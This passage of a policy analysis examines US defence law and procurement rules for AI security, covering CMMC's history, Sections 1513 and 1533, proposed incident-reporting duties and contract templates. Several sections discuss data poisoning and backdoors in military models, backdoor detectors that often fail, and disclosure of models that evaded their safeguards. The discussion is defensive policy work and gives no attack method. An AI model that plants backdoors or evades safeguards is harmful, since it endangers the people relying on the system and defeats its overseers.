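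None of the three documents due by the end of August 2026 appears to be public. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, noted that the mid-June deadline for the status update had passed but did not say whether the department had met it. The update and the August report were due to congressional committees, so the department may have delivered both privately. That would satisfy the law, but contractors would still not know what to prepare for.

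### The slow path of contractor certification

Section 1513 tells the Secretary to build on existing frameworks where feasible, and names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Its history suggests how long the AI rules might take:

- **Fiscal 2020:** A provision in that year's defence act started the process.
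- **2020:** The department introduced CMMC, with five levels and assessments by outside auditors.
- **2021:** After a review, it cut the levels to three and let more contractors assess themselves.
- **2022–2024:** The programme was largely on hold while officials wrote the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*.
- **10 November 2025:** The first phase began, with self-assessments.
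- **13 July 2026:** The department suspended the second phase, which would have required outside audits from November.

A memo of 3 September then told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside audits from their contracts. In late October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the second phase was still suspended at the time of a congressional hearing on 18 November.

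CMMC took nearly six years to get from an act of Congress to its first phase. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031. They could come sooner, since the department would be extending a programme instead of creating one. But it can't sensibly extend CMMC until it decides how much of it to keep. Section 1513 would let the Secretary use a different route, but he has no deadline for doing so.

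The department suspended the second phase, saying that the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person firm told the November hearing that preparing for and passing an audit would cost just under $200,000. That is almost $40,000 per employee. He wanted the department to mark more clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay, but he did not ask it to lower its standards.

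In summer 2026, 78 percent of contractors surveyed said they were still working towards certification despite the Phase 2 pause or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The survey came from Redspin, whose staff include certified assessors, so it has an interest in that result.

### Weighing security against speed

Section 1513 requires the Secretary, when writing the contractor rules, to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. It does not specify how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify.

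Hegseth had already indicated a preference for speed in the AI strategy memorandum he issued three weeks after the act became law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, quotes the memorandum. In it, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. By contrast, Thiel discovered child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B more than a year after the dataset was published.

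There is a reasonable case for limiting the burden. If small firms cannot afford to comply with the rules, the department will have fewer suppliers and depend more heavily on each. Soldiers may also go without a useful tool while its maker completes the paperwork. But I expect anyone weighing these burdens against security to undervalue security, because delays and compliance bills appear immediately and suppliers complain about them, while nobody can identify a backdoor that a precaution prevented.

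### The assessment team

Section 1533 creates a group under the department's chief digital and AI officer, with members from the military services, the combatant commands and other offices. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the group's main task is to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses or is considering. The method must include test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers made a model. It must also let the department rely on assessments by other agencies, so the department could use tests by CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluated DeepSeek.

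The documentation rules could be a second way to find out what is in a model's training data, and unlike the contractor framework, they have a deadline. The section does not set how detailed the documentation must be. The team closes at the end of 2030, and another part of the department then takes over its work.

The department must actually assess only its "major" AI systems. To count as major, a system must meet three conditions:

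- It affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as personnel management.

A chatbot for the whole department would probably qualify. The vehicle detector would not if only 60 analysts used it, even if their reports helped to choose targets. Counting each system's users separately also misses shared parts. If 20 detectors had 60 users each and all came from one pretrained model, 1,200 people would depend on that model, but none of the detectors would reach the threshold. The team could correct this in its own guidelines by also counting the systems built on each model.

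### Proposals to make contractors report problems

The 2026 act tries to keep bad components out. Two later proposals concern what happens when somebody notices a problem.

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme for the fiscal 2027 defence act. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, described the draft on 2 June, two days before the full committee was due to consider it. The defence department would name an official to collect and track reports and make sure the problems were fixed. A reportable vulnerability would be any weakness that could materially affect a mission, compromise a system's integrity, create a safety risk or cause unauthorised behaviour. A poisoned dataset used to train a working detector would easily meet that definition.

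Such a programme could reveal shared faults that no single agency would recognise. If users of three different detectors told the same official about missed trucks, and their reports listed each detector's datasets, the official might suspect a common source. The draft would also protect reports from subcontractors at any level, but it still depends on people inside the contracting chain and does not clearly give an outside researcher like Thiel a way to report.

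Wiley warns that contractors might become reluctant to share unfinished models if they had to report every weakness. The draft gives them limited protection, since it rules out only penalties based on the report "alone". The subcommittee evidently also wanted AI models deployed quickly, since the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* lists a "rapid deployment framework" for them alongside the reporting programme.

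The second proposal, a Senate bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, targets the largest suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on it in October. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department. They would have to:

- describe their security practices and say who has access to their models' weights and training
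- disclose sabotage of their data or models, and occasions when a model evaded its safeguards
- report national-security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material
- confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

The bill, titled the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is mainly about insiders and theft. It would help if an employee tampered with training data. It would help less if someone poisoned a web page before the company collected it, because the company may never discover the problem, and the 72 hours begin only when it does. The duties that Vincent lists also do not include naming the datasets used to build a model.

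The threshold would probably cover several leading developers, since the department's 2025 agreements with four of them were worth up to $200 million each. It would leave out the small firm that made the vehicle detector and most companies that fine-tune open models for the military. These companies have fewer staff to check their data, but they also supply fewer systems. A large developer's model can be used across the whole department, so starting with the largest contracts is defensible.

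### The October 2026 contract templates

The department has written new contract language for AI, but for a different purpose. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates for buying language models, which the department's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued on 20 October 2026. One helps officials decide what information to demand, one sets out what bidders must submit, and one puts the requirements into the contract.

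The templates enforce President Trump's order that language models bought by the government be truthful and ideologically neutral. They follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires agencies to get certain documents from suppliers. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists the minimum:

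- a policy on acceptable use
- "model, system and/or data cards", which are short descriptions of a model, a product or a dataset
- material to help users
- a way for users to give feedback

A data card could help an agency trace poisoned data, even if the official who asked for it was worried about political bias. But the requirement's "and/or" wording apparently lets a supplier provide a model card without a data card. The requirement also covers only language models, so it would not apply to an image model like the vehicle detector.

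According to the guidance, companies closer to the original developer can generally provide more information about a product. A reseller may therefore have to supply less than a developer would. This is realistic, since a company cannot hand over records it never received, but it means that the department may be least able to trace the data behind products that have passed through the most companies. A contract could address this by requiring the reseller to name the original model and its developer, which any honest reseller should be able to do.

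The templates appeared about ten months after the policy they carry out. Section 1513 is almost as old as that policy, but no framework has been published under it. The templates show that the department can put AI requirements into contracts within a year when its leaders want to, though the comparison is a little unfair because asking for existing documents is much easier than designing security controls.

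The purchasing rules may also change for other reasons. On 27 October Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, ordered a study of how the department can adopt commercial AI on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the study will assess whether the regulation that the Secretary must amend under Section 1513 suits such purchases.

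### Which risks existing security practice covers

Section 1513 directs the department to draw on established standards, especially NIST's 800 series of security publications. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council, suggests that this will work for many risks. It divides the data into seven components, including training data, testing data and model weights, and compares the risks to each with ordinary security practice. Many of the risks are familiar. Encryption, access controls and continuous monitoring protect model weights from theft much as they protect other valuable files. Sherman warns against treating AI as so new that decades of security experience no longer apply.

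Sherman finds at least two exceptions, data poisoning and backdoors. Access controls and encryption do not help if the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it. CMMC has the same limitation. A contractor could pass its strictest audit and still train the vehicle detector on a corrupted copy of xView, because the audit checks whether the contractor protects confidential information. Sherman recommends filtering poisoned examples out of training data and testing models for backdoors, using methods that researchers are still developing.

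For every kind of risk, he also advises organisations to "Know Your Supplier", which means checking that the companies they deal with follow good security practice. This is sound advice for a contractor buying labelled images from a company, but it is harder to follow for a dataset scraped from millions of websites, whose owners may not know that their content is being used.

Courtney finds a related gap inside the department. One set of officials handles cybersecurity and another tests whether a system performs well in operation. Neither the 2026 act nor the department's testing manual makes deliberate attacks a formal part of the performance tests, so a system could do well in realistic trials and still have a backdoor. Section 1533's standard method may eventually bring cybersecurity and performance testing together, but Courtney thinks June 2027 is too late for projects already under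 way.

He proposes three levels of approval, to replace separate reviews by each military service that often take three to six months:

| Level | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis aids, predictive maintenance | A 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting | Full testing under a joint authority |

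Courtney would require every model that moved between services to come with an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), including a list of the pretrained models inside it and the results of simulated attacks. This idea has some support in Congress, whose explanatory statement to the act says that policies on software bills of materials should extend to AI "where feasible". Courtney would also require simulated attacks in every AI purchase, including tests for poisoning and of the integrity of pretrained components.

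The proposal addresses the two risks that Sherman says ordinary practice misses, and it puts the most effort into the most dangerous systems. Courtney admits he has not estimated the cost and that the services will resist giving up control over certification. The tests he wants also do not work reliably yet. TrojAI's detectors often failed on unfamiliar backdoors, so a 72-hour scan would catch malware much more dependably than poisoning.

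The vehicle detector would probably belong in level 2, as an aid to intelligence analysis. If the Air Force certified it, the Army and Navy could adopt it after a short review of how well it fitted their own systems. That would save months of repeated work, but a backdoor that the Air Force missed could then spread to all three services. The Army and Navy could reduce this risk by accepting the Air Force's performance results but running their own backdoor scans, preferably with a different scanning tool.
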